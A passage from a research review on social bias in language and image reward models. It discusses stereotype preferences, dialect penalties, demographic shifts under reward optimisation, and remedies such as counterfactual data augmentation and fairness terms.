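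Results on StereoSet were more stable. Adding an instruction to continue the text changed 13–23% of the choices, but the preferences on gender, profession and race that differed from zero kept their direction. The finding that reward models favour gender stereotypes is therefore better supported than any claim that a particular model prefers men or women.

### Avoiding a stereotype by changing the subject

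A reward model can avoid stereotypes by favouring a reply that has nothing to do with the prompt. To check for this, Ghazaryan and Dönmez also compared each stereotypical reply with the unrelated one. Four of the five models scored the stereotypical reply higher in 87–95% of pairs, as a useful reward model should when the other reply is irrelevant.

InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most strongly in the table above, scored the unrelated sentence higher in 56% of pairs. OffsetBias-8B, which was trained on data designed to remove biases, did so in 69%. Across the 16 reward models, those that favoured the anti-stereotype more also tended to have a weaker preference for relevant text (rank correlation 0.63). Sentence length did not explain the pattern.

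If developers used such a model to pick the best of several replies, it might discard a good story about a male engineer in favour of a worse one that avoids the subject. But the problem may be partly an effect of the test, because without an instruction to continue the text, a reply about a knee may not be clearly wrong. With that instruction, InternLM2-7B favoured the unrelated sentence in only about 13% of pairs. Its overall avoidance of stereotypes also disappeared, with the stereotype winning 55% of pairs instead of 41%.

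A reward model can look unbiased because it hardly distinguishes sense from nonsense. In Elle's audit, three of the seven reward models chose about equally among the stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and unrelated replies. UltraRM, a more capable model, favoured stereotypes across all the groups in StereoSet. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used a different prompt and got a similar result for the 13-billion-parameter version of UltraRM, which favoured the stereotype in 68% of pairs.

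### Penalties for dialect

Mire and colleagues compared texts in African American and mainstream English. They also tested whether reward models still scored the better of two responses higher after software had converted the prompt and both responses into African American English. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Because both responses were in African American English, any penalty for the dialect itself would cancel out, so the drop means that the models were worse at ranking responses by quality.

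The direct comparisons between dialects are more relevant. When the software had converted the text, the models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. When people had rewritten the text, the results ranged from 0.34 standard deviations in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of African American English, and nine of the models significantly favoured African American English.

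The first set of results fits a penalty for dialect, but the second mostly contradicts it. In the first set, awkward conversions may have lowered the dialect's scores. The human-written pairs in the second set came largely from social media and had no prompt, unlike the text reward models normally score.

Mire and colleagues also gave the models prompts in African American English and compared replies in the two dialects. All 17 models scored the mainstream reply higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. These replies were software conversions too, so the same doubt applies. It is also unclear how a fair reward model should score them, because in a study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

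Unfamiliarity could explain a good part of any dialect penalty. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave nine base language models the same reasoning problems in mainstream and African American English. The average log-probability per token was about 0.56 lower for the African American English versions. If raters' preference for predictable text were as strong as the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57, this difference alone would produce a penalty of about 0.32, and 58 raters in 100 would choose the mainstream text. The penalty would still harm speakers of African American English, even if no one thought them less competent.

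*The Dialect Tax* also tested ten reward models by changing the dialect of the question while keeping the answer the same. Eight models gave significantly different scores, but the direction depended on the task. On average, answers to algorithm problems scored higher when the question was in mainstream English, while answers to logic and planning problems scored higher when it was in African American English. All the effects were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations. A simple penalty for the dialect's speakers would not reverse between tasks. These comparisons test the effect of the user's dialect, not the output's. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) also varied the prompt rather than the output, and found that identical responses earn more reward when the prompt mentions white or male people.

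### Adding "I am a woman"

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, changed the apparent speaker of a response by putting "I am a woman", "I am a man" or nothing in front of the same text, then recorded which version a reward model favoured. They trained their own reward models, mostly on advice from Reddit, where users' votes showed which of two comments was more popular.

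One of these models, built on Llama 2 and trained on a legal advice forum, scored the prefix "I am a woman" above no prefix in 98.8% of cases and above "I am a man" in 90%. It also scored "I am a man" above no prefix in 93% of cases.

A second test gives some idea of the size of the preference, which these percentages don't measure. The model normally picked the more popular comment 79% of the time. When the researchers put "I am a man" before the more popular comment and "I am a woman" before the other, its accuracy fell by 9 percentage points. The prefixes therefore changed the model's choice in a noticeable minority of pairs, but the content of the comments still decided most cases.

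This contradicts a simple penalty for women. Many people see law as a male-typed field, so lack-of-fit theory predicts that a woman's legal advice will score lower. The preference for the woman's prefix also appeared in all four Reddit forums studied, including one about human resources, a field in which women did relatively well in Lyness and Heilman's company data. The theory would predict the largest advantage for women in that forum, but the prefixes seemed to matter less there than in the others.

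Expectancy-violation theory could explain why a woman who gives good legal advice would get extra credit. A more ordinary explanation is that Reddit users vote for comments that include personal experience, and a reward model learned to favour any sign of it. That would explain why both prefixes scored higher than no prefix, but not why the woman scored higher than the man. Few people begin legal advice by stating their gender, so the test is weak evidence of how the models would score a natural response by a woman.

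The results depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Anthropic's dataset, in which people compared AI-written responses, scored responses higher without a gender prefix than with one, and the woman's prefix did at least as well as the man's. Raters' dislike of false claims could explain this, since an AI that says it is a man or a woman is making one. The results on race were noisier, but "I am white" tended to score higher than "I am black", whereas models trained on Reddit votes showed the opposite pattern.

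Kumar and colleagues also asked the base models directly which response was better, before any preference training, and the models' preferences differed. After training on Reddit votes, they all favoured the woman's prefix. This suggests that the votes mattered more than the base model, although the two measurements used different methods. Preference data can evidently make models respond to demographic cues, even in a direction that theories of prejudice don't predict.

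### Whose preferences do reward models match?

Some audits compare a reward model's preferences with people's, rather than comparing its scores for two texts. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used the PRISM chatbot ratings, which came from over 1,500 people around the world. It calculated how often each of nine reward models preferred the same response as a person, then compared these agreement rates across demographic groups.

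The gap in agreement between the highest and lowest gender groups was 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model. For religion it was 7.8 to 16.1 points. This comparison exaggerates the difference between gender and religion, because the gap between the highest and lowest of many small groups tends to be large by chance. One model's 10.1-point gap between religions was not statistically significant.

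The small gender gaps don't rule out a fit penalty. If men and women both marked down a story about a female engineer, the scores of a reward model that did the same would match both groups' ratings equally well. In Heilman and Haynes's portfolio experiment, for example, the penalty for women did not depend on the evaluator's gender.

Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions from the perspective of different groups. Answers from a woman's perspective scored slightly higher than those from a man's (−5.47 against −5.57), and answers from a non-binary person's perspective scored lowest (−6.02). The low non-binary score could reflect a penalty for unfamiliar groups, but it could also reflect weaker answers. The texts were not matched across groups, and a language model may write a less convincing answer when it imitates a group that appears less often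 in its training data.

Elle's 2025 audit compared seven reward models with American opinion surveys covering 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer, and Elle turned the scores into percentages for the comparison. The models tended to match the same groups best, particularly people from the American South and people with less formal education. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67.

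This method's conversion of scores to percentages depends on the scale of the scores, which is arbitrary. A model with closely spaced scores will produce nearly even percentages, and so will match any group whose members are evenly divided. The ranking of groups may therefore partly reflect the spacing of the scores rather than whose views the model rewards. Neither study of group agreement tests whether reward models penalise counter-stereotypical text.

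### From reward models back to raters

The StereoSet results are not enough to conclude that human raters also favour gender stereotypes, partly because the 16 reward models are not independent. Many share a base model, preference data or both. For example, Skywork-8B and INF-ORM-70B are both built on Llama 3.1, and the training data for INF-ORM-70B came from Skywork's. Their StereoSet results are within 4 percentage points of each other in every category.

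Base models also seem to explain the pattern on race. The reward models that significantly favoured the racial anti-stereotype were the seven highest-ranked on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model recognises the better response. But across all the models with a RewardBench result, including the DPO policies, the link between ranking and this preference disappeared within families that share a base model.

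Similar overlap appears in a test that has little to do with stereotypes. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) had eight reward models score abstracts of research papers from eight fields. Average scores differed between fields, and the pattern for five of the other seven models correlated above 0.8 with that of NVIDIA's Nemotron model. If the biases of 16 reward models had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the formula for correlated raters implies that they would provide about as much evidence as two independent models. No one has measured that correlation for stereotypes, but 12 out of 16 is clearly weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent.

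Many of the labels also came from AI. Eurus-7B was trained partly on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores, INF-ORM-70B on GPT-4o's estimates of how much better each preferred response was, and InternLM2-7B on a mixture of human and AI-made data. Mire and colleagues list UltraFeedback among the public datasets used to train the models they audited. Any bias may also come partly from pretraining, like the preferences that Christian and colleagues traced to it.

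The 11 DPO policies offer a clue about pretraining. Their implied score for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the trained policy's probability, π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model's, and β is a constant. Dividing by the starting model's probability removes whatever that model already favoured, so the score reflects only what changed in preference training. On gender and occupational stereotypes, these policies clustered near zero, while the dedicated reward models mostly favoured the stereotype. This is what one would expect if the dedicated models had inherited the preference from pretraining and not learned it from labels.

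This evidence is weak, however, because the two groups of models differ in training data as well as method. Several of the DPO policies also favoured unrelated sentences over coherent ones, in one case about 94% of the time. Policies that score this poorly might not show a preference for stereotypes even if they had learned one from the labels.

Two reward models from the Tulu 2.5 family both have 13 billion parameters, but one was trained on UltraFeedback and the other on a broader mixture of preference data. The first scored the stereotype higher in 62% of all 2,123 StereoSet pairs, and the second in 56%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the choice of preference data probably affected the result. The UltraFeedback model, which showed the stronger preference for stereotypes, was trained on labels from GPT-4, so it is especially risky to treat such a preference as the opinion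 of human raters.

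## What happens in image generation?

In image generation, researchers can trace a bias from human choices to outputs because large sets of those choices are public and several reward models were built on the same base model, CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on pictures and captions, not preference ratings, to score how well a picture matches a piece of text. If a reward model built on CLIP favours male engineers and CLIP itself doesn't, the preference data are the most likely source.

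### From annotators' choices to finished videos

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues examined two datasets of human choices between AI-generated images, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. They kept images of people doing one of 42 activities, such as baking, fishing or sweeping, and looked at pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. Annotators favoured men for 18 of the 26 activities that had enough pairs in HPDv2, and women for 11 of the 18 that had enough in Pick-a-Pic.

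Neither majority is convincing. If each verb were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about 48% of the time. Counting verbs also leaves out how strong each preference was and whether it followed a stereotype. For example, annotators who favoured men fishing and women baking would come out nearly even overall.

The opposite leans may reflect different instructions to annotators. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that Pick-a-Pic annotators were told to click the image they personally preferred, while HPD annotators had to consider aesthetic appeal, image quality and the match to the prompt.

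Cai and colleagues also report a strong preference for White people, who made up 43% of the HPDv2 distribution and 40% of the Pick-a-Pic one. But they don't describe any adjustment for how often annotators saw each group. If White people made up the same shares of the people annotators saw, these figures would show no preference. Image generators do produce mostly White people. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of workers with four versions of Stable Diffusion, and a classifier labelled 59% of them White.

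Cai and colleagues generated 100 images for each combination of verb, ethnicity and gender, then used the reward models to score them against prompts that didn't mention gender. They also used the reward models to tune a video generator. The table gives the average score for images of men minus the average for images of women, and the share of men in the tuned generator's videos (converted from the paper's bias score).

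| Reward model | What its preference data favoured | Lean towards men, in standard deviations | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with the video generator untuned | No preference data | −0.07 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | Men for 18 of 26 verbs (HPDv2) | 0.60 | 96% |
| PickScore | Women for 11 of 18 verbs (Pick-a-Pic) | −0.12 | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | Unknown (unreleased data) | −0.10 | 61% |
| Built to favour women | Women in every man–woman pair | −0.74 | 65% |

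HPSv2.0 is the clearest case of preference training creating a bias. Training on HPDv2 moved CLIP's scores 0.68 standard deviations towards men, and the shift was large in all seven ethnic groups. The reported effect size implies that the shift had a standard deviation of about 0.43 across verbs. If that variation is roughly normal, the scores moved towards men for about 94% of the verbs. The 42 verbs include baking, cleaning, sweeping and shopping, so HPSv2.0 almost certainly gained a general preference for men, not just in stereotypically male activities.

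The other rows are harder to explain. PickScore's and HPSv2.1's leans towards women don't differ significantly from CLIP's, yet both models moved the videos a long way towards women. HPSv2.1 moved them further than the reward model that the researchers had trained to favour women. A reward model's average lean is therefore a poor guide to how much it will change a generator. Differences in score scale could explain part of this, as could some other feature that the reward models favour and that is more common in pictures of women. The study didn't include a video generator tuned with CLIP alone, which would have been a useful control.

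Ethnicity changed much less than the paper suggests. It reports that the over-representation of White people, measured as how far their share exceeded an even split, fell from 0.64 to 0.37 after tuning with HPSv2.0. With seven groups, an even share is about 0.14, so no group can fall further below it than that, yet several reported values do. The calculation seems to have counted only the groups that appeared in the videos. Only White and Middle Eastern people appeared after tuning with HPSv2.0, so an even share rose from a quarter to a half. On this reading, the share of White people was 89% before tuning, 87% after tuning with HPSv2.0, and 93% after tuning with HPSv2.1.

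### Scoring faces against jobs

Jobs are a better test of fit than verbs, because people have clearer ideas of what a job requires. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) found that people rated image search results higher when they matched the stereotype for a career. This looks like a lack-of-fit penalty, but the images also differed in quality. Labroots, in *google image search results can shift gender bias*, quotes Matuszek's example of searches for female construction workers, where many top results were models in "skimpy little costumes" posing on a jackhammer. A rater could mark those pictures down without doubting that women belong in construction.

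Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used more closely matched images. Within each set, the pictures differed mainly in the person's race and gender. Five reward models scored them against prompts such as "A photo of a nurse". Across occupations, the gap between women's and men's scores correlated with the share of women in the occupation in US labour statistics. Male faces tended to score higher for male-dominated jobs, and female faces for female-dominated ones.

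However, male faces also scored higher for a substantial number of majority-female jobs, while female faces had no similar advantage in majority-male jobs. A penalty for counter-stereotypical faces combined with a general preference for men would produce this result.

The generators have a similar asymmetry. Gupta and Brown found men in 96–97% of pictures of engineers, though 16% of American engineers are women. But men appeared in 58% of the pictures of ten occupations the study classed as historically female. In the US, 82% of social workers are women, yet three of the four Stable Diffusion versions drew men in 71–80% of their pictures of social workers. If these generators had only exaggerated stereotypes, they would have drawn more women in these jobs than there really are.

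Abdel Magid and colleagues found the strongest effects in CausalFace, a dataset of images that show little besides faces. The effects were weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, which shows people in occupational settings. The researchers suggest that uniforms and backgrounds partly suppress the influence of gender.

A calculation shows how that could work. Suppose a picture is equally likely to show a nurse or an engineer, and that 87% of nurses and 16% of engineers are women. Judging by the face alone, a woman has an 84% chance of being the nurse and a man has a 13% chance. Suppose the person is also wearing scrubs, which are 100 times as common in pictures of nurses as in pictures of engineers. The chances rise to 99.8% for a woman and 94% for a man. If a reward model's score follows this probability, the gap between the woman and the man shrinks from 71 percentage points to 6.

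Low expectations should weaken in the same way, because a uniform is evidence that the person does the job. A general preference for men should not depend on the uniform. But faces may also be smaller in pictures that show a whole workplace, which could weaken any bias that depends on the face.

### When optimisation changes the person

Abdel Magid and colleagues then tested what happens when a reward model steers an image generator. The generator turns random noise into a picture, and different noise gives a different picture. They used ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the noise in small steps to raise the reward model's score.

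For each of 15 occupations, the researchers first searched for noise that made the generator draw a particular kind of person, such as a Black female doctor, from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor working in a hospital. They then optimised the noise for 100 steps with the same prompt. Before and after optimisation, a classifier compared each picture with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender. As a baseline, the researchers also optimised a score that depends only on fine detail in the image and is not learned from people or captions.

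| Score being maximised | Non-White people who became White | Women who became men | Men who became women |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89% | 16% | 13% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 39% | 10% |
| CLIP | 36% | 26% | 13% |
| PickScore | 21% | 11% | 12% |
| Fine detail only | 20% | 9% | 3% |

The figures for race average the results for people who started as Asian, Black or Latino. In the baseline, where the score had nothing to do with people, about a fifth of them became White. The share was no higher with PickScore, but far higher with HPS and ImageReward. White people stayed White 99% of the time with HPS and 97% with ImageReward.

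A return to the generator's default, a White person, can't explain most of the change, because the results depended on whether the optimisation raised or lowered the score. The researchers had to search for the starting noise because the generators rarely draw non-White people unprompted, so any strong disturbance might have returned the picture to the default. But they also ran the optimisation in reverse to lower the scores. With HPS, only about 25% of non-White people then became White, and 16% of White people became Black, compared with 0.2% when the score was raised.

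The exact percentages are less reliable. The default settings give each reward model a different weight, so the optimisation may have been stronger for some than for others. The classifier also relies on CLIP, so optimising a score from CLIP, or from a model built on it, might change the classifications more than it changes what a person would see.

Poor fit probably does not explain the change in race. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest across the datasets, even for prompts asking for a "dishonest" person. A reward model that followed racial stereotypes should have favoured White people for flattering descriptions but not for insulting ones. VQAScore did roughly that, ranking White people above Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones. It scores a picture by asking a visual question-answering model whether the picture matches the prompt,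 and does not rely on preference ratings.

The results for HPS conflict with those of Cai and colleagues, who found that both versions of HPS scored White people lower, relative to other groups, than CLIP did. They generated new images for each ethnicity, so the pictures of some groups may have been better. The matched images are stronger evidence, but the conflict suggests that HPS may not favour White people in every version or for every kind of picture.

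### Poor fit, general preference or a guess about the prompt

A reward model that scores a picture of a male engineer above one of a female engineer may be penalising a poor fit between gender and job, or it may favour men in any job. It may also have learned that someone who types "engineer" probably has a man in mind. The score would then reflect a guess about what the user wants rather than a judgement that the picture of the woman is worse. That guess might often be right for a single request, but it could still do harm once developers optimise a generator against the score.

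The correlation with labour statistics could reflect a guess about the unstated gender or a penalty for counter-stereotypical images. Naming the gender in the prompt would help to separate the two. If a woman scored against "a female engineer" still received a lower score than a man scored against "a male engineer", guessing could not explain the gap. None of these studies ran that test with occupations.

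Mannering and colleagues ran a similar test with attractiveness. They prompted the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised the noise with the reward model HPSv2.1. The average predicted attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. This rise can't be explained as a better match to what the user wanted, because the prompt asked for an unattractive face.

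They also traced this bias back to people. In their experiment, 47 participants ranked sets of four faces, believing that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Between two real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge only image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the rankings may have influenced those ratings. Faces that seemed more familiar did not rank significantly higher, which is modest evidence that a preference for familiar faces did not cause the bias.

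Four of the five preference-trained reward models had the same bias towards attractiveness. When the researchers edited 40 facial attributes one at a time, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the scores of PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 (0.49 to 0.68), but it was not among the five strongest for CLIP. The correlation was 0.30 for ImageReward, whose annotators' instructions put less emphasis on personal taste. Those instructions evidently didn't prevent racial bias, since ImageReward turned three quarters of non-White people White.

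Attractiveness might also explain the puzzle in the video results. Mannering and colleagues found that optimising faces with HPSv2.1 turned 61 men into women and only three women into men, and made many faces look younger. If HPSv2.1 and PickScore give attractive faces higher scores, and generators tend to make faces more attractive by making them more feminine, tuning would produce more women even if the models did not score women higher for being women.

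Preferences treated as general can come from very few people. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which scores how beautiful an image is. The paper reports that images whose captions mentioned women were more likely to score highly than those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people, and that the predictor's design followed the taste of one man, LAION's founder.

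The general preferences for men in HPSv2.0 and for attractive faces in four reward models are absent or much weaker in CLIP, so they probably came from preference training. The match between faces and jobs does not need such training, because Abdel Magid and colleagues describe it across a group of models that includes CLIP and VQAScore. When they optimised pictures of workers with CLIP alone, twice as many women became men as men became women. Human raters may have strengthened this match, but the study did not test whether it is stronger in the models that learned from ratings. The image evidence therefore shows that reward models can learn social biases from people, but it does not show that they learned a lack-of-fit penalty from them.

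### What does not carry over to text

A picture of an engineer usually has to show someone who looks like a man or a woman, whereas a text can leave gender out. Matching the prompt is also a larger part of the task for images. The score from an annotator or reward model depends partly on whether the person shown is a plausible engineer, so beliefs about who engineers are can legitimately affect it. A story that calls its main character an engineer has already met that part of the request, so guesses about what the prompt calls for should matter less.

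Some of the strongest visual biases have no close equivalent in prose. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimising with PickScore raised the rate of sexualisation by about 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men. A text reward model might favour descriptions of attractive characters, but it can't respond to a face or to bare skin in a story that doesn't describe them.

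Optimisation also works differently for images and text. ReNO can alter a picture through many tiny changes, each chosen to raise the score, and these can turn one person into another. A language model writes in whole words, and developers usually train it by making high-scoring responses more likely. The 89% for HPS therefore doesn't indicate how many female engineers would become men in stories.

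## What reaches the finished model, and what reduces it?

Developers release the policy, not the reward model, so a penalty in the reward model's scores matters only if training passes it on to the policy's outputs. Gaebler and colleagues showed that this can happen with a bias they had added to the labels. Nobody seems to have traced a penalty for counter-stereotypical text from ordinary ratings to a finished model. The closest study concerns a related bias, in which a model answers the same request differently depending on the person mentioned in the request.

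In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Başar Demir, Emily Shen and colleagues at Meta trained a small language model with reinforcement learning, using a Skywork reward model. Their prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether they mentioned a man or a woman, or a Black or a white person. The main experiment used only pairs where this should make no difference, such as requests for cooking instructions.

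Training raised the model's reward on separate prompts that didn't mention anyone, but its answers to the two prompts in a pair differed more than before. Three AI judges rated the trained model worse at keeping the substance, tone and assumed ability the same across a pair, and at avoiding uninvited comments about the group. The gap between groups also widened on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan.

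Several things limit what this result shows. The starting model had been trained on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people, and it was even-handed but unhelpful, so there was a lot of room for bias to grow. The judges' agreement beyond chance was only fair. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotyping, the trained model showed less bias on ambiguous questions than the starting model. A wider gap on DiscrimEval also doesn't mean that women or Black people fared worse.

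### Why one bonus cancels and another doesn't

The reward model scored an identical response higher under the man's prompt than under the woman's in 74% of comparisons, and higher under the white person's prompt than under the Black person's in 69%. The average difference was about 0.24 in both cases. A constant bonus of this kind has no effect on training, so it would not explain the widening gap.

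The reason lies in the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each reward, *r*<sub>i</sub>, with the group's average, r̄, and standard deviation, *s*:

$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

If three responses to the man's prompt score 1, 2 and 3, adding a bonus of 0.24 to each score also raises the average by 0.24. Every *z* stays the same, so the policy learns what it would have learned without the bonus.

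A preference among responses to the same prompt does not cancel out. Demir and colleagues looked for such a preference by grouping the responses by prompt.

| Response written for | Extra reward under the man's or white person's prompt |
|---|---|
| A man | 0.38 |
| A woman | 0.09 |
| A white person | 0.33 |
| A Black person | 0.15 |

The first two numbers would be equal if the only bonus were a constant one. Their average, 0.23, is the constant bonus. Half their difference, 0.15, is a second bonus for responses scored under the prompt they were written for. For race, this second bonus is 0.09.

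If a response written for a man and one written for a woman are equally good overall, each scores 0.15 higher than the other under the prompt it was written for. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that is about 54 to 46, close to the 55 to 45 of the engineer example. GRPO responds to this difference, and the researchers had set the pull towards the starting model very low, so a small preference could grow. The responses in this comparison contained none of the gender or race words on the researchers' list, so the reward model must have been reacting to something subtler, such as the choice of advice.

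Here the reward model is favouring answers tailored to a group, which differs from a lack-of-fit penalty, but tailoring can still follow a stereotype. One trained model's description of the job of a "male change management executive" covered strategy, risk and performance. Its description for the female executive added the role of "Inclusion Champion" and the claim that women excel at the job through empathy and better listening. This model had been trained with one of the remedies described below, which evidently did not prevent the stereotyping. A reward for tailoring could therefore make outputs more stereotypical even if raters never penalised a poor fit.

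### Preference training and gender-diverse people

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 versions of four open models at different stages of training. Some had been trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), some had been trained on preferences with DPO, and some had been trained both ways. Each version continued sentences such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and", and a classifier judged whether the continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows how many percentage points more often negative portrayals occurred for transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people than for men and women.

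| Model | Base | DPO only | SFT only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 12.3 | 13.1 |

DPO alone clearly narrowed the gap in the two Pythia models, left it almost unchanged in Llama 7B and widened it in Llama 13B. When applied after SFT, DPO widened the gap by about 3 points in two models and by less than 1 in the others. Llama 13B's gap more than tripled over SFT and DPO combined, but almost all of that increase occurred during SFT, so the two stages need to be assessed separately.

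Ovalle and colleagues also calculated the reward implied by each DPO model for stigmatising sentences, such as one calling a group unfit for professional work. In 51% to 92% of pairs, depending on the model, the sentence had a higher implied reward when it named a gender-diverse group than when it named a group of men or women. This resembles a reward for stereotypical text. However, the prompt was a question about which of the two groups was "more likely" to match the description, so the higher rewards could reflect which prejudices are common. The version about men or women may also have a lower reward because it is a more unusual sentence.

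### Models that favour women

Recent evidence mostly suggests that finished models write about more female engineers and reject fewer female applicants, although the reverse might be expected if reward models penalise women in male-typed jobs.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares stories about people in 15 occupations, written by four successive versions of OLMo 3, a fully open model. The prompts did not state the person's gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after a final stage of training on tasks that a program can check. A 3.14-fold increase in the odds would take a model from making 30% of its engineers women to making about 57% of them women.

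The largest step, from the base model to SFT, is hard to interpret because the base model received a differently worded prompt. The later versions all had the same prompt, so the step from SFT to DPO is a fairer test of preference training. That step multiplied the odds in favour of women by 1.2 (0.18 in log-odds), although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. This shift is nearly as large as the 0.20 penalty in the engineer example, but in the opposite direction.

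Occupational stereotypes persisted. Across all versions, the odds that a character was a woman were over 1,000 times as high for a secretary as for a carpenter. When the prompt stated the character's gender, post-training made the content of stories about men 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied, but stories about women gained only 0.27 after SFT and no significant amount after the later stages.

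Hiring tests show a similar reversal. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested language models on real entry-level job advertisements, using pairs of applications that were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back men 1.92 percentage points more often than women and white applicants 2.12 points more often than Black applicants. Of the 12 newer models tested on gender, ten significantly favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Of the 13 newer models tested on race, nine significantly favoured Black applicants. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gender or race gap.

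Other tests also found that models favour women. In a Japanese setting, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models together scored women about 0.2 standard deviations above otherwise identical men, though the difference was not significant for Llama 3.3 70B. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men across all its models. Non-binary applicants generally received the highest ratings for their qualifications but had no consistent advantage in hiring.

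Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' safety and alignment training first reversed the bias and later moved it towards zero. This is plausible, since developers use such training to discourage biased treatment. But only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, and comparing finished models can't show which training stage changed them. Ordinary preference data can shift models in the same direction, as when the reward models learned from Reddit votes to favour "I am a woman".

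The simple prediction that raters' doubts about women end up as a bias against women in the finished model therefore fails for most recent models. The raters may still have had doubts, because most of these tests average over jobs and so, like the WinoGender results, can miss a penalty for poor fit. For example, a model that favoured women by 5 points in female-typed jobs and by 1 point in male-typed jobs would favour them by 3 points on average and appear to have no bias against them. Poor fit would still lower women's scores by 2 points in the male-typed jobs and men's scores by 2 points in the female-typed jobs.

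### Clearer instructions for raters

The earliest place to intervene is the rating stage. Clear criteria should limit the effect of low expectations, but no study seems to have given one group of human raters clearer instructions than another and checked whether the resulting reward model was less biased.

Demir and colleagues instruct their AI judges to imagine the same prompt with the group swapped before scoring a response, and to state whether their assessment would change. A human rater could do this with the story about the female engineer. This may catch disapproval as well as low expectations, because the rater has to examine the judgement itself and not just the evidence. Raters would also learn from the instruction what the researchers were looking for, and some might overcompensate.

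Language models can overcorrect when told to avoid bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found that one prompt meant to reduce bias made LLaMA 13B up to three times as likely to hire women as otherwise identical men. AI models now supply much preference data, so a similar instruction could add a new bias to the labels while removing an old one.

### Adding matched pairs to the data

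A second remedy changes the dataset instead of the raters. Kumar and colleagues made three extra copies of each pair of responses, put statements such as "I am a woman" in front of them, and kept the original winner. The statements were chosen at random, so they carried no information about which response had won.

The same could work for stories. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs in which a man's story competes with a woman's, and the man's story wins 55. Researchers add 300 copies of these pairs with the characters' genders assigned at random, so the man's story wins about 150 of the copies. It then wins about 205 of all 400 pairs, or 51%, and the learned penalty falls from 0.20 to 0.05. This assumes that changing the gender doesn't change which story is better, as Kumar and colleagues assumed for their prefixes.

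In their experiment, the prefixes then had much less influence on which response the reward model chose, and its accuracy on the original data hardly changed. Training with gender statements also gave some protection against statements about race, though less than training on race directly. But the new reward models markedly preferred responses with no identity statement at all. That may be reasonable for legal advice, where the statement usually doesn't matter. In fiction, a similar preference could teach a policy to leave out characters' gender. Some reward models similarly avoid stereotypes by favouring irrelevant text.

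Bharadwaj and colleagues went further, adding training pairs for each of their five style features in which the response with that feature always lost. Reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases before this training and 32.5% after it, with no real change on RewardBench. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not been favouring responses altered to include lists or flattery more than people did, so the extra pairs overcorrected. With gender, making the male engineer always lose would replace one bias with another, so random assignment is the better choice.

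### Fairness terms in reward training

Researchers can also keep the dataset and change what the reward model optimises. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (a different team from InstructGPT's), added a term that favours similar margins between winners and losers across the data. If *a*<sub>i</sub> is the margin for pair *i* and there are *n* pairs, one version of the term uses Jain's index:

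$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i a_i^2}$$

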